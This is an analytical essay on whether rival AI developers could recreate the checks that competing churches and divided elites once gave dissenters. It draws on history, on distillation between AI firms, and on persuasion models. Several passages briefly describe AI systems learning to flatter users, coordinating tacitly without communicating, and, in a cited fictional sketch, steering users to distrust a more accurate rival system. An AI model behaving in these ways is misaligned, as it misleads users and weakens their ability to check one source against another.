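# Whether competing AI systems would recreate pluralism among persuaders

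## What is pluralism among persuaders, and what would AI systems have to do to recreate it?

Pluralism among persuaders exists when several persuaders with separate interests and resources reach the same public and contradict each other on important matters. A persuader is any person, institution or AI system that shapes what many people believe, whether or not it intends to, such as a church, a ruling party, a newspaper or a chatbot. Past rulers often struggled to manage belief because the people who did the persuading quarreled with each other. AI systems now do some of that persuading. Almost a billion people use them in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Several rival companies build these systems, and it is an open question whether their rivalry would limit anyone's control over belief as quarrels between bishops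 or party factions sometimes did.

An imaginary schoolteacher in a provincial town thinks the governor has no right to jail people without trial. The town has one church, and the governor appoints its priest. The school teaches from the church's books, and the only printer needs the governor's licence. The teacher hears only that the jailings are lawful and that decent people approve. Some of her neighbours may well agree with her, but she cannot find out without speaking up, and if she does, she will lose her job at the town's only school.

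If there were a second church across the square, with its own income and a bishop who had quarrelled with the governor over land, the bishop would have a reason to have the prisoners' names read out on Sunday, even though he does not care about the teacher and may not support liberty. The teacher would learn how many prisoners there are and see that a few hundred people sat through the sermon without walking out. The second church would also run a school, which might hire her.

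### What a rival did for a dissenter

The second church provided disclosure, visible disagreement, shelter and exit. AI systems could provide some of these and not others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Disclosure means a rival makes public what another persuader hides. The rival needs a motive and access to the facts, but not goodwill. An AI system could do this by answering fully where another system is vague or misleading. But a chatbot mostly answers the questions its users think to ask, while a preacher who reads out the prisoners' names reaches people who didn't know there was anything to ask about.

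Visible disagreement helps even when the rival is wrong about everything else. People who privately object to something may keep quiet because they assume everyone else approves, and a public contradiction shows them that opinion is not unanimous. Chatbots are worse than sermons at this too, because a congregation hears a sermon together and each member knows that the others heard it. Someone who gets a dissenting answer on her phone learns that one system produced it, but almost nothing about what her neighbours think.

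Shelter is the protection of people and organisations. The second church had buildings, salaries, lawyers, and a bishop whom the governor would hesitate to arrest. No model has any of these, so shelter would have to come from the developer, the company or institute that trains an AI system and decides how it behaves. For instance, a developer could keep a banned group's account open or refuse to give the police its users' conversations.

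Exit means that followers can leave one persuader for another. It also affects those who stay, because a priest who knows that his congregation can move to another church has to be careful about what he preaches. Changing assistants is much easier than changing churches, but whether it achieves anything depends on how different the new assistant is from the old one.

A rival inside the regime can also do this. An elite split, meaning an open or hidden division within the ruling group, gives challengers allies or room to act, as when a minister protects the critics of a colleague he wants to bring down. Sociologists who study protest count such divisions among the openings that help a movement succeed, although the movement also needs a grievance and an organisation of its own. But rivalry does not always create an opening, since rival churches and factions have sometimes agreed on persecuting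 dissenters while agreeing on nothing else.

### How two brands come to share an ancestor

How developers build AI systems partly determines whether different brands act as rival persuaders, like churches in the same town.

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the program predicts this text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the program predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information about language and the world but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the base model on examples of good answers. They also have people compare its answers, then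 reward the kinds people prefer and penalise the others. Finally, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and access to the web. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of ChatGPT, a system built around GPT-5 and several other models.

AI systems can become alike at any of these stages without their developers copying each other. Two developers with no contact may still pretrain on much of the same internet text. If the people who compare answers at both companies tend to prefer answers that agree with them, both models will learn to flatter. Flattery would then be a shared failure mode, a fault that appears in several developers' systems at once.

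Closer relationships between models are also common. A model lineage is a family of AI models descended from the same base model or trained on each other's outputs. Companies build on existing models because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and starting from someone else's work costs far less. A company can put its own name on a chatbot that runs on another company's model, or further train a base model that another developer has released. It can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Some researchers have used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system.

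Google (2026) announced jointly with Apple that the next generation of Apple's models, which help power the assistant Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. When Apple introduced that generation, it described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" that all developed from a common initial foundation, but it did not explain Gemini's role in that foundation. A person who consults both Siri and Gemini is therefore quite possibly getting answers from related models under different brand names.

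Customers do not always learn of the connection. The software company Cursor launched a programming model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted traces of Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation, in a post that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. This is a fair defence, and it shows that one model can derive from another to varying degrees. A programming tool is also unlikely to sway anyone's politics, but the same method could be used for other kinds of model.

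Distillation between competitors is harder to see, because companies that do it have little reason to disclose it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, was asked about it under oath during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechRound, citing the *New York Times*, he replied that AI companies generally distil other AI companies, and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. "Partly" could mean a lot or very little. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The accusation comes from one company, which has a commercial and political interest in making it.

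Most of the alleged copying targeted skills such as programming and the use of software tools. But Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. If that is true, DeepSeek used the outputs of an American model to make a Chinese one differ from it on the questions a dissenter would ask. A shared lineage is therefore a reason to check whether two systems give the same answers on politics, but not proof that they will.

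### Counting developers and counting voices

The number of developers is easy to establish. The number of independent voices is not, and it can be much smaller.

Researchers studied this problem in automated decisions before today's chatbots existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They proved that this can lower the overall quality of the group's decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each member alone. Showing that a shared model is good therefore doesn't resolve the worry about sharing it.

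Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea from identical systems to systems with common parts. Their example was a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use similar screening software. They proposed that decision-makers that share components, such as training data or a base model, tend to fail the same people. Their tests supported this for shared training data but gave mixed results for shared base models. To measure the effect, they divided the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected by chance, which is the product of the systems' separate failure rates.

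The same ratio applies when a person checks one AI system against another. Suppose that three systems each mislead their users on one question in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will mislead on the same question only once in a thousand, so someone who consults all three will nearly always find a contradiction when one of them misleads her. If the systems err on exactly the same questions in the same way, all three will mislead her one time in ten, a hundred times as often, and consulting the second and third won't help her catch the error. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between. Their errors are correlated if they are wrong on the same questions in the same way more often than chance would produce. Agreement on true answers is not a concern, because accurate systems would agree even if they were independent.

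A related quantity is the effective number of voices: the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. In the simplest case there are n equally reliable sources, each pair of them has errors with the same correlation r, and the listener takes their average. Setting the variance of that average equal to the variance of an average of independent sources gives

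effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With five developers and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the result is 5/3, or about 1.7 voices. Adding more developers hardly helps, because the number never gets above 1/r, which is two here.

This formula works better for estimates of a quantity than for politics. People don't average a sermon for the governor with a sermon against him, and one voice that disagrees with the others about the jailings may be worth more to the teacher than any calculation would show. The choice of questions matters even more, because systems could get a high effective number by making unrelated mistakes about medieval history while all making the same mistake about the governor.

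The number of developers still matters, because the four services depend on different things. Disclosure and visible disagreement depend on what the systems tell people, so two companies that offer the same model under two names count as one. Shelter depends on ownership, so the same two companies count as two, each with its own lawyers and its own reasons to resist an order. Exit requires both a different owner and different answers. Conversely, a single developer could offer a conservative assistant and a radical one that contradict each other, which would look like debate, but the developer could end it whenever it chose.

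### What would have to hold

To recreate pluralism among persuaders, AI systems would have to meet four conditions at once: they differ on what matters, they do not coordinate, no one controls all of them, and people hear more than one of them.

"What matters" here means only the questions on which a persuader could lead people to accept domination, such as whether a ruler has a right to obedience, whether the people in jail have done anything wrong, whether anyone else objects, and whether resistance is hopeless. Two systems might disagree about taxes, immigration and the merits of every party, yet both assure their users that an emergency decree is normal. Two others might give the same answer to 99 questions in a hundred but disagree about the decree. An average rate of disagreement would wrongly rank the first pair as more plural, even though only the second pair disagrees on a question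 that matters in this sense.

Coordination means AI systems acting together, either by communicating or by each predicting what the others will do. Systems that reason alike might coordinate without any message or agreement, if each works out which answer the others will give and gives the same one. Competition between developers does not guarantee that this won't happen, because the companies compete for customers but their systems do not necessarily have opposing goals.

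Capture occurs when one owner, government or coalition controls formally separate persuaders through payment, pressure or law. The governor does not have to merge the two churches if he can pay both bishops, threaten them, or forbid all sermons about prisons. Capture can happen even to systems that would otherwise differ a great deal, so measurements of how models behave today cannot rule it out.

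The last condition concerns the audience, and the other three could hold without it. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) imagines an America in which the political right consults one AI system, the far left another and the middle a third, while a few academics and hedge funds pay for a fourth that is more accurate and widely disliked. The right's system becomes very good at making its users distrust the accurate one, and the competitors focus on the shrinking number of people who have not yet chosen. Eventually almost everyone with resources listens to a single system and hands more and more decisions over to it. Gooen calls the piece speculative fiction, and it provides no evidence, but it illustrates how AI systems could contradict each other constantly while hardly anyone is in a position to hear it.

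## How did divided elites and rival churches open space for dissent, and when did they not?

Most of the historical evidence on conflict among persuaders comes from dictatorships where generals and party bosses fell out, and from countries where several churches competed for the same believers. Some of these conflicts protected dissenters, others did not help them, and a few put them in more danger.

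### When the rulers fall out

The best-known claim about elite splits comes from the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who compared the end of dictatorships in Latin America and southern Europe. They wrote in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986) that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions within the regime.

They distinguished hard-liners, who think the dictatorship can and should last, from soft-liners, who think it will eventually need some kind of electoral approval. Soft-liners want to loosen controls while they can still set the terms, and they need partners outside the government because elections have little credibility if no respected figures will stand in them. So they let a newspaper criticise a minister, or let some exiles come home. This makes speaking out less risky. People who privately dislike the regime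 try a little criticism, see that nothing happens to them, and find out how many others agree. The opposition may soon be much larger than the soft-liners intended, and hard-liners who want to crush it must first overcome resistance from the soft-liners.

Dictators have more to fear from insiders than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. But a coup often just replaces one dictator with another, so these numbers are evidence that elites split, but much weaker evidence that people outside the elite could speak more freely afterwards.

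Geddes (2004) objected in *Authoritarian Breakdown* that O'Donnell and Schmitter's rule was based on military governments and holds mainly for them. Few transitions after the Soviet collapse began with a split in the old regime, and most transitions in Africa didn't either. Geddes attributes the difference between regimes to what the quarrelling insiders stand to lose.

Army officers usually care more about the army's survival and unity than about governing. They may disagree about whether the army should take, keep or give up power, but most want to be on the same side as the other officers, because the worst outcome is one part of the army shooting at another. When they quarrel badly over the economy or who should be the next president, returning to the barracks is an attractive way out, since most of them keep their careers.

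An attempted coup in Spain in 1981 shows how much a coup's outcome can depend on what officers believe about each other. The plotters seized parliament and expected the rest of the army to join them. King Juan Carlos telephoned the senior commanders and told them he would resist. Some obeyed out of loyalty, but others took the call mainly as a sign of which side most of their colleagues would take. Geddes thinks most of the officer corps would probably have gone along with the coup if the king had not got through, and one of the plotters later concluded that next time they should cut his phone line.

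Members of a ruling party want office, and every faction is better off if they all keep it. A faction that loses an argument still gets some of its policies and some of the patronage, but it may lose both if it brings down the party. So most members stay quiet and wait to see who wins.

Under a personal dictator, a rival faction compares what it gets now with what it could expect from a plot. Suppose a plot succeeds with probability p. The faction stays loyal as long as

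S > p × W + (1 − p) × F,

where S is the value of its present share of the spoils, W is what it would gain by winning, and F is what failure would bring, which may be prison or death. A ruler with good spies keeps p low, so he can keep S low too. This balance tends to break when he falls ill or runs out of money.

Geddes tested the argument on nearly all non-monarchical dictatorships between 1946 and 2000 that lasted at least three years. Among those that had ended by 2000, excluding regimes that a foreign power kept in place, military regimes lasted 8.5 years on average, personal ones 15, and single-party ones nearly 24. After she controlled for wealth, growth and region, military regimes were still 3.6 times as likely to break down as personal ones, while single-party regimes were only a third as likely as personal ones. The risk for a military regime was therefore about eleven times that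 for a single-party one.

These figures fit her explanation but don't prove it, because she measured how long regimes lasted, not how often their members quarreled. Party regimes might also last longer because they watch their citizens better, or because more people benefit from them.

Room for dissent can grow or shrink while a regime survives, so regime breakdown is also a poor measure of it. Geddes describes economic crises in which every kind of ruling group divides into intransigents and moderates. Personal rulers tend to push out the moderates, some of whom then join the opposition. Ruling parties often try to reduce discontent by granting modest political rights. In both cases the opposition gains something from the split without the regime falling. But factions whose jobs depend on the same regime can also hate each other for decades without telling the public anything it could use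 against that regime.

### Bishops who had to compete for the poor

Churches are closer to the schoolteacher's problem than generals are, because their work is to persuade people. In the 1970s, when authoritarian governments ruled much of Latin America, Catholic bishops denounced them in some countries and kept quiet or helped them in others. In *Rendering unto Caesar*, Gill (1997) attributed the difference to competition from Protestants and from what he calls "spiritist" sects.

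Gill treats a church somewhat like a firm that wants to keep its customers. For centuries the Catholic Church had a near-monopoly in Latin America, and bishops did best by staying on good terms with the rich and the government, because the poor had no other church to go to. Gill (2015) recounts in *Religious Liberty Benefits All Faiths in Latin America* that many rural villages saw a priest once a year. When Protestant missionaries began to win over the people the Church had neglected, the bishops first tried to have the state restrict them. Where this failed, they copied the missionaries, with Bibles, literacy campaigns, community projects and small local worship groups. In 1941 a Chilean priest, Alberto Hurtado, caused a scandal with a book in whose title he asked whether Chile was a Catholic country.

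When the generals took over, a bishop who supported them risked confirming what poor Catholics already suspected, that the Church sided with the powerful, and by then those Catholics had another church to go to. Gill therefore predicts that bishops would oppose a dictatorship where they faced competing churches and tolerate it elsewhere.

His figures for twelve countries have become an exercise in a statistics textbook. mldata's *sleuth-ex2017* (2005) reproduces them, and R Documentation's *Catholic stance* explains the columns. The competition column measures the growth of rival religious groups between 1900 and 1970, presumably in percentage points of the population. The quality-of-life index combines life expectancy, infant mortality and literacy. The repression score is an average civil-rights rating under authoritarian rule up to 1979.

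| Country | Bishops opposed the regime | Competition | Quality of life | Repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Yes | 15.5 | 79 | 5.0 |
| Brazil | Yes | 12.0 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Nicaragua | Yes | 5.6 | 55 | 4.3 |
| El Salvador | Yes | 5.5 | 64 | 4.4 |
| Panama | Yes | 4.4 | 79 | 5.7 |
| Ecuador | Yes | 2.9 | 69 | 3.7 |
| Guatemala | No | 6.3 | 54 | 3.5 |
| Bolivia | No | 4.1 | 39 | 4.3 |
| Honduras | No | 3.1 | 53 | 3.0 |
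| Argentina | No | 2.7 | 85 | 5.3 |
| Paraguay | No | 2.1 | 75 | 5.2 |
| Uruguay | No | 1.2 | 86 | 4.7 |

Competition averages 7.65 in the six countries where the bishops opposed the regime and 3.25 in the six where they did not. Poverty and repression explain the difference much less well. Quality of life averages 69 in the first group and 65 in the second, and repression averages 4.7 and 4.3. If you pair each country in the first group with each in the second, the one from the first group had more competition in 30 of the 36 pairs. If competition made no difference, a pattern at least this strong in the predicted direction would occur by chance about one time in thirty.

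Twelve countries is still a very small sample, and Chile and Brazil account for much of the gap in averages. Without them, the gap narrows, with averages of 4.6 and 3.25. Ecuador and Guatemala contradict the pattern.

The sorting of bishops into two groups is also open to dispute. A reviewer in The Christian Century's *Rendering Unto Caesar, by Anthony Gill, and Religious Politics in Latin America* thought, from his own observation, that Guatemala's bishops had opposed their regime far more effectively than El Salvador's, though he called both cases mixed. But Thiede and Carnes, in *Filling the Gaps in Civil Society*, chose El Salvador as one of two countries where the Church was decisive in advancing democracy. The disagreement affects Gill's result less than one might expect, because the two countries had similar amounts of competition. If the two countries switch groups, the averages become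 7.8 and 3.1.

### Chile's shelter and Argentina's silence

Gill mainly compares Chile and Argentina. Chile's generals overthrew the socialist president Salvador Allende in 1973, and Argentina's took power in 1976. Both said they were saving a Catholic country from Marxism. Medilien and Steigenga (2025), in *Understanding the Catholic Church’s Behavior Under the Dictatorships*, report that a Chilean commission recognised at least 40,018 victims, of whom the regime killed or forcibly disappeared 3,065. Estimates of the dead in Argentina reach 30,000.

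The Chilean Church's leaders condemned the bloodshed of the coup but at first asked Chileans to cooperate with the new government, which many of them expected to be temporary. They turned against it as the arrests and disappearances went on.

In 1973, an interchurch committee for peace began helping victims of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile. It closed in 1975 under pressure from Pinochet, and the archbishop of Santiago, Cardinal Raúl Silva Henríquez, then created the Vicariate of Solidarity inside his own archdiocese. Pinochet could not close this office without attacking the Catholic Church itself. The Vicariate gave legal help to people the police had arrested, helped families look for missing relatives, and passed information on abuses to the press and international organisations.

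Davis (2007), in *Katharine Davis on the Role of the Catholic Church in Politics*, cites the sociologist Mara Loveman's term "moral shield" for the protection the Church gave other human rights groups. That protection was limited, since by 1975 the regime had expelled more than 300 Catholic priests, and the cardinal himself faced accusations of fraud and had restricted access to the media.

The Church was also much better at protecting people than at changing their minds. The bishops encouraged Chileans to vote against Pinochet's constitution in 1980, but only a third of voters did. In the 1988 plebiscite that ended his rule, 43 percent still voted to keep him for another eight years. Protection may be more useful to a dissenter than persuasion, since a family with a missing son needed a lawyer more urgently than majority support.

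In Argentina the bishops largely welcomed the coup and raised human rights cases only in private, if at all. The Church cooperated with the military during interrogations. The hierarchy also sanctioned and suspended its own dissenting priests, and ignored the deaths and disappearances of clergy whom the regime called subversive. Catholics who objected to the disappearances could join a Protestant church, but no powerful church was on their side.

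### Was it the competition?

Medilien and Steigenga think Gill is wrong about the cause, or at least that competition from Protestants was only a small part of it. Their main evidence is timing. Chilean Protestants grew from about 63,000 in 1930 to 418,000 in 1960, but that was a rise from 1.5 percent of the number of Catholics to just under 6 percent, so it is not obvious that the bishops should have been frightened. In both Chile and Brazil, reforms that later looked like a response to Protestants had begun in the 1920s, before the competition became serious. The immediate problem then was a shortage of priests. Some Chilean parishes had one priest for 10,000 people spread over more than a thousand square kilometres, so bishops organised lay Catholics to do part of the work, which brought the Church closer to the troubles of the poor.

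They also argue that each church mostly carried on as before. Chilean and Brazilian bishops already had decades of experience with social reform, while the Argentine hierarchy had been allied with the army since the 1930s. No church was united. In Brazil, the progressive wing prevailed only by a slight majority, and part of the conservative wing ran anti-communist campaigns for the regime with money from São Paulo's elite. In Chile, a minority of bishops praised the coup, and the state media covered them extensively while limiting coverage of the cardinal's side.

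Medilien and Steigenga's objection about timing is partly unfair. They ask why the Chilean Church would wait decades to respond to a competitive threat that began in the 1930s. But in Gill's account, the Church began moving towards the poor in the 1940s, which made it readier to defend them in 1973. His account can't easily explain reform in the 1920s, though, because that came before the competition.

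I find their Argentine evidence more damaging to a simple reading of Gill.

The bishops there did notice the Protestants and asked the state for help. Juan Perón's government took Protestant programmes off the radio, and a communications director later said this was in response to the archbishop's petitions. A church that fears losing its members can serve them better or ask the ruler to get rid of the competitor, and its choice probably depends on whether the ruler is willing.

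Evidence from inside a single country avoids some of these problems, because the national government and the instructions from Rome are the same everywhere. Trejo (2009), in *Religious Competition and Ethnic Mobilization in Latin America*, studied why Catholic clergy in parts of Mexico promoted indigenous movements. He argues that the clergy ignored poor indigenous parishioners while they had a monopoly. Then American Protestants arrived, and Catholics began to demand what their Protestant neighbours were getting: social services, a say in running the church, and worship in their own language. The clergy could not decentralise the Catholic hierarchy, and few people trusted them because they had sided with landowners for centuries. So they backed indigenous movements instead to keep their members.

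Trejo tested this with life histories, case studies and his own database of 3,553 indigenous protest events in Mexico's 883 indigenous municipalities between 1975 and 2000. That is a far better basis for a statistical argument than twelve countries, but missionaries may have gone first to places where people were already discontented.

Hale's *Religious Institutions and Collective Action* (2017) explains indigenous activism mainly by how the Catholic Church governed itself. Hale spent nine months in the field and interviewed 60 people in two Mexican states. In Chiapas, where local Catholics had a large part in running the church, there was a great deal of indigenous activism. In Yucatán, where the clergy kept control, there was very little. This is hard to reconcile with Trejo's argument that the clergy turned to politics because they could not decentralise. Perhaps the formal hierarchy stayed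 as it was while villages in Chiapas took over much of the daily work. With only two states, it is hard to rule out other differences between them, but Hale's explanation covers what competition alone does not, which is how villagers get the organisation they need to make much use of a bishop's change of heart.

### When rivalry made things worse

Adam Smith thought the number of rivals was decisive. His friend David Hume had proposed that the state pay the clergy to make them lazy, because preachers who live on donations compete by stirring up superstition and hatred. Smith replied in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that zealous preachers are dangerous only where the state tolerates a single sect or where two or three great sects divide a society. He thought their zeal would be harmless if there were two or three hundred sects, or a thousand.

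His reason was that each party in a political struggle looks for a large sect as an ally. The winning party then owes its sect a favour, and the sect generally asks first for its rivals to be silenced. A preacher with one small congregation among hundreds has nothing to offer a politician. The preacher is also surrounded by people who disagree with him, and has to learn some moderation to get along.

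Chile does not fit Smith's argument well, because the Vicariate arose where there was one enormous church and a few much smaller ones. A church the size of a village congregation could not have employed the Vicariate's lawyers or made Pinochet hesitate. The Church's size enabled it to shelter people, but also made its support worth seeking. Christianity Today's *Protestants Are Drawn into Vicious Guatemala Crossfire* reported that Pinochet's government was also courting Chile's Protestants, whom earlier generations had persecuted. The Protestant competitors whose growth may have pushed the bishops into opposition were thus potential allies of the dictator.

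Competition between churches could be deadly when the public wanted persecution. In *Witch Trials*, Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ (2018) argue that the great age of European witch-hunting was a contest between Catholics and Protestants for believers. Most people thought witches were real and harmful. By prosecuting them, a church showed that it could protect its followers from the devil, and it had the most reason to do this where people could choose the other church.

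Leeson and Russ collected data on more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft in 21 European countries over five and a half centuries, and compared them with when and where more than 400 Catholic–Protestant conflicts took place. More religious conflict went with more trials, while bad weather, low incomes and weak states explained little. Germany, where the Reformation began, had nearly 40 percent of the trials. Spain, Italy, Portugal and Ireland, where Protestants never seriously threatened the Catholic Church, together had about 6 percent. Battles are only a rough measure of competition for believers, and much of Germany also had small local courts with no higher authority to restrain a panic. Still, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that a second church is a protection in itself. The accused had two churches to appeal to, but both believed in witches. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit,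 attacked the trials in a book he published anonymously in 1631.

### What nobody in the elite disputes

A shared belief can survive fierce competition because neither side has any reason to attack it. Two American political scientists found a milder version of this pattern in modern democracies.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller modeled how ordinary people form political opinions. In his model, they receive arguments from politicians, experts and journalists, reject those they recognize as contrary to their values, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind first. People who follow politics closely receive more arguments and are better at noticing which ones come from the other side.

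This predicts that when the elite is divided, the most attentive citizens will be the most divided, since each picks up the arguments of his own side. It also predicts that when the elite agrees, the most attentive citizens will be the strongest supporters of the agreed policy, because they have heard the case for it most often and have seldom heard one against. American opinion on the Vietnam War showed both patterns. Early in the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. After leading liberals turned against it, well-informed liberals did too.

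So paying attention does little to protect people against a consensus. Zaller defined elite domination as elites leading citizens to opinions they would not hold if they had the best available information and analysis. He thought the main defence was variety among experts, so that people of every political leaning have a competent expert who shares their values and will object when there is reason to.

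In *Toward a Theory of Press–State Relations in the United States* (1990), Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of opinions in the news to the range among officials. He studied the *New York Times*'s coverage of American funding for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, from 1983 to 1986. While Congress fought over the money, the *Times* published plenty of criticism. When the opposition in Congress collapsed in 1986, critical opinion in the *Times* dwindled, although polls showed that most Americans still opposed the funding.

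That case involved one newspaper and one issue, long before people could look up dissenting views on a phone. But the mechanism doesn't require censorship or a common owner. If ten newspapers all rely on the same officials to decide what is debatable, they will debate what those officials debate and ignore the rest. AI systems could conceivably do the same if their developers all decide that an assistant should present only the range of respectable opinion.

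### What the useful rivalries had in common

The rivals who helped dissenters had resources that the regime did not control. Chile's bishops had feared persecution when church and state were separated in 1925, but the separation strengthened them. Medilien and Steigenga point out that the Church no longer needed the approval of an unfriendly bureaucracy. It also had an international network that could send money and carry news abroad. *Old Allies, New Opponents*, a working paper on the Church and the military in Chile between 1973 and 1979, focuses on the Church's resources. The Argentine bishops had relied on the army for decades to protect their position, so helping dissenters would have meant opposing their own protector. Private ownership alone does not guarantee independence. In the 1990s, Peru's intelligence chief bribed the owners of television channels. An AI developer funded by subscribers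 can probably refuse a government's demand more easily than one funded by government contracts, but it still needs permits and electricity, which the government could withhold.

Followers also had to be able to leave, and the persuader had to care if they did. When the Argentine state took Protestants off the air, it made leaving harder and relieved the bishops of the need to compete. Even where people can leave freely, a church that is losing followers may go back to the government for help. Gill (1995) argues in *The institutional limitations of Catholic progressivism* that after democracy returned, bishops who lacked the resources to keep up with the Protestants went back to lobbying the political and economic elite.

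The effect of letting followers leave for a rival depends on what they want. Poor Chileans wanted protection from the police, while many Germans in 1600 wanted protection from witches. Medilien and Steigenga make a related complaint that Gill takes people's religious demands as fixed and so can't explain why defending the poor was a way to win them over. Similarly, if users leave an AI assistant that tells them unwelcome things about a ruler they admire, competition will push developers towards flattery.

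Finally, the rivals had to disagree about the regime itself. Catholics and Protestants in Chile disagreed about the Pope and the saints, but those disputes did not help prisoners. The cardinal and the generals agreed about much, including the dangers of Marxism, but they disagreed about whether a government may make its opponents disappear. Davis reports that the bishops' conference would not support the junta's Declaration of Principles, which tried to connect the junta's actions with Catholic doctrine. Pinochet could still call himself a defender of Christianity, but Chilean Catholics could see that their bishops had declined to agree.

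## Does competition between persuaders force out the truth?

Chile's bishops helped expose the disappearances because they disagreed with the generals about them. Economists have studied a more general case, in which several persuaders compete for one listener and none cares whether she learns the truth. She sometimes learns it anyway, depending mainly on what the persuaders disagree about and what evidence each can get.

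### A second prosecutor and a defence lawyer

Most of this research builds on Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In the model, a sender wants a receiver to do something. The sender cannot lie about the evidence but chooses what evidence to gather. The receiver knows how the sender gathered it and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

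Their example is a criminal trial. Everyone knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Without any evidence, she would acquit everyone and be right 70 times in 100. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and he must report whatever he finds.

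An investigation that correctly separated the guilty from the innocent would get the prosecutor 30 convictions. He does better with one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that the chance of guilt in those 60 cases is exactly one half, and she convicts in all of them. He cannot get more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

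The judge understands all of this and reasons correctly. But she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would have been right just as often if she had heard nothing, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) analyzes persuasion by several senders, each of whom can order any investigation he likes. A sender can then add to what the others reveal but can't remove any of it. So if no sender wants the judge to know more than she already does, the outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no sender gains by changing his own choice while the others keep theirs.

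By this result, adding a second prosecutor need not change anything. Both prosecutors want the 60 convictions, and more evidence could only free some of the innocent people convicted, so neither adds any. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because if one prosecutor has already revealed everything, the other cannot undo it. But both prefer the outcome with 60 convictions, and Gentzkow and Kamenica find it reasonable to expect the least informative equilibrium because the senders prefer it.

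A defence lawyer wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty. On his own he would order no investigation, because the judge would then acquit everyone. When he faces the prosecutor, he has a reason to order a further test on the 60 people the judge is about to convict, to identify the 30 who are innocent. Whenever the judge is unsure, the side she is about to rule against gains from evidence that would change her verdict on some of the defendants. In the only remaining equilibrium, she always learns the truth and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

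Both versions have two senders, neither of whom cares about the truth. The judge does well only when the second sender wants the opposite verdict and can investigate whatever the prosecutor has investigated.

### A secret that both sides want to keep

Gentzkow and Kamenica then change the trial to give the lawyers a shared interest as well. The defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the only open question is whether the CIA obtained his confession legally or by torture. The lawyers still want opposite verdicts, but neither wants to reveal the CIA's interrogation methods to terrorist organisations, which could use the information to train their members.

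A number c measures how much the lawyers care about this secret compared with the verdict. When c is below 4, the lawyers reveal everything, as in the ordinary trial. When c is between 4 and 25, the judge's final probability that the confession was legal is either at most 1/2 − 1/√c or at least 1/2 + 1/√c. With c = 16, she may end up no more than 75 percent sure either way. In that case, if the prior is 0.3 as before, she is right 75 times in 100, compared with 70 times if she hears no evidence and 100 times if the lawyers have no shared secret. When c is above 25, neither lawyer wants to reveal anything.

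They also consider two firms that advertise the quality of their products. Either both products are bad, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. Customers always find out whether the second firm's product is better, because one of the firms benefits from revealing the answer, whichever it is. But customers may never find out whether both products are good or both are bad, because neither firm wants to announce that both are bad. AI developers may be in a similar position. They have good reason to expose each other's faults, but much less reason to expose a fault that all their systems share.

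### When competition hides more than collusion would

A defence lawyer succeeds because he can investigate the prosecutor's case. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that without such access, competition can increase or reduce the information revealed.

Two companies each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it will probably work for them. Each company can run a test that shows every customer whether its drug will work for them, or reveal nothing. If neither company tests, each sells to 25 percent of the customers. If both test, each sells to 34 percent, because some of the cautious customers start to buy. But if only one company tests, it sells to 20 percent and its competitor to 40 percent, because most customers learn that the tested drug will not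 work for them, and those who always buy choose the other one. Each company therefore sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so the customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would test both drugs, because that would maximize their combined sales.

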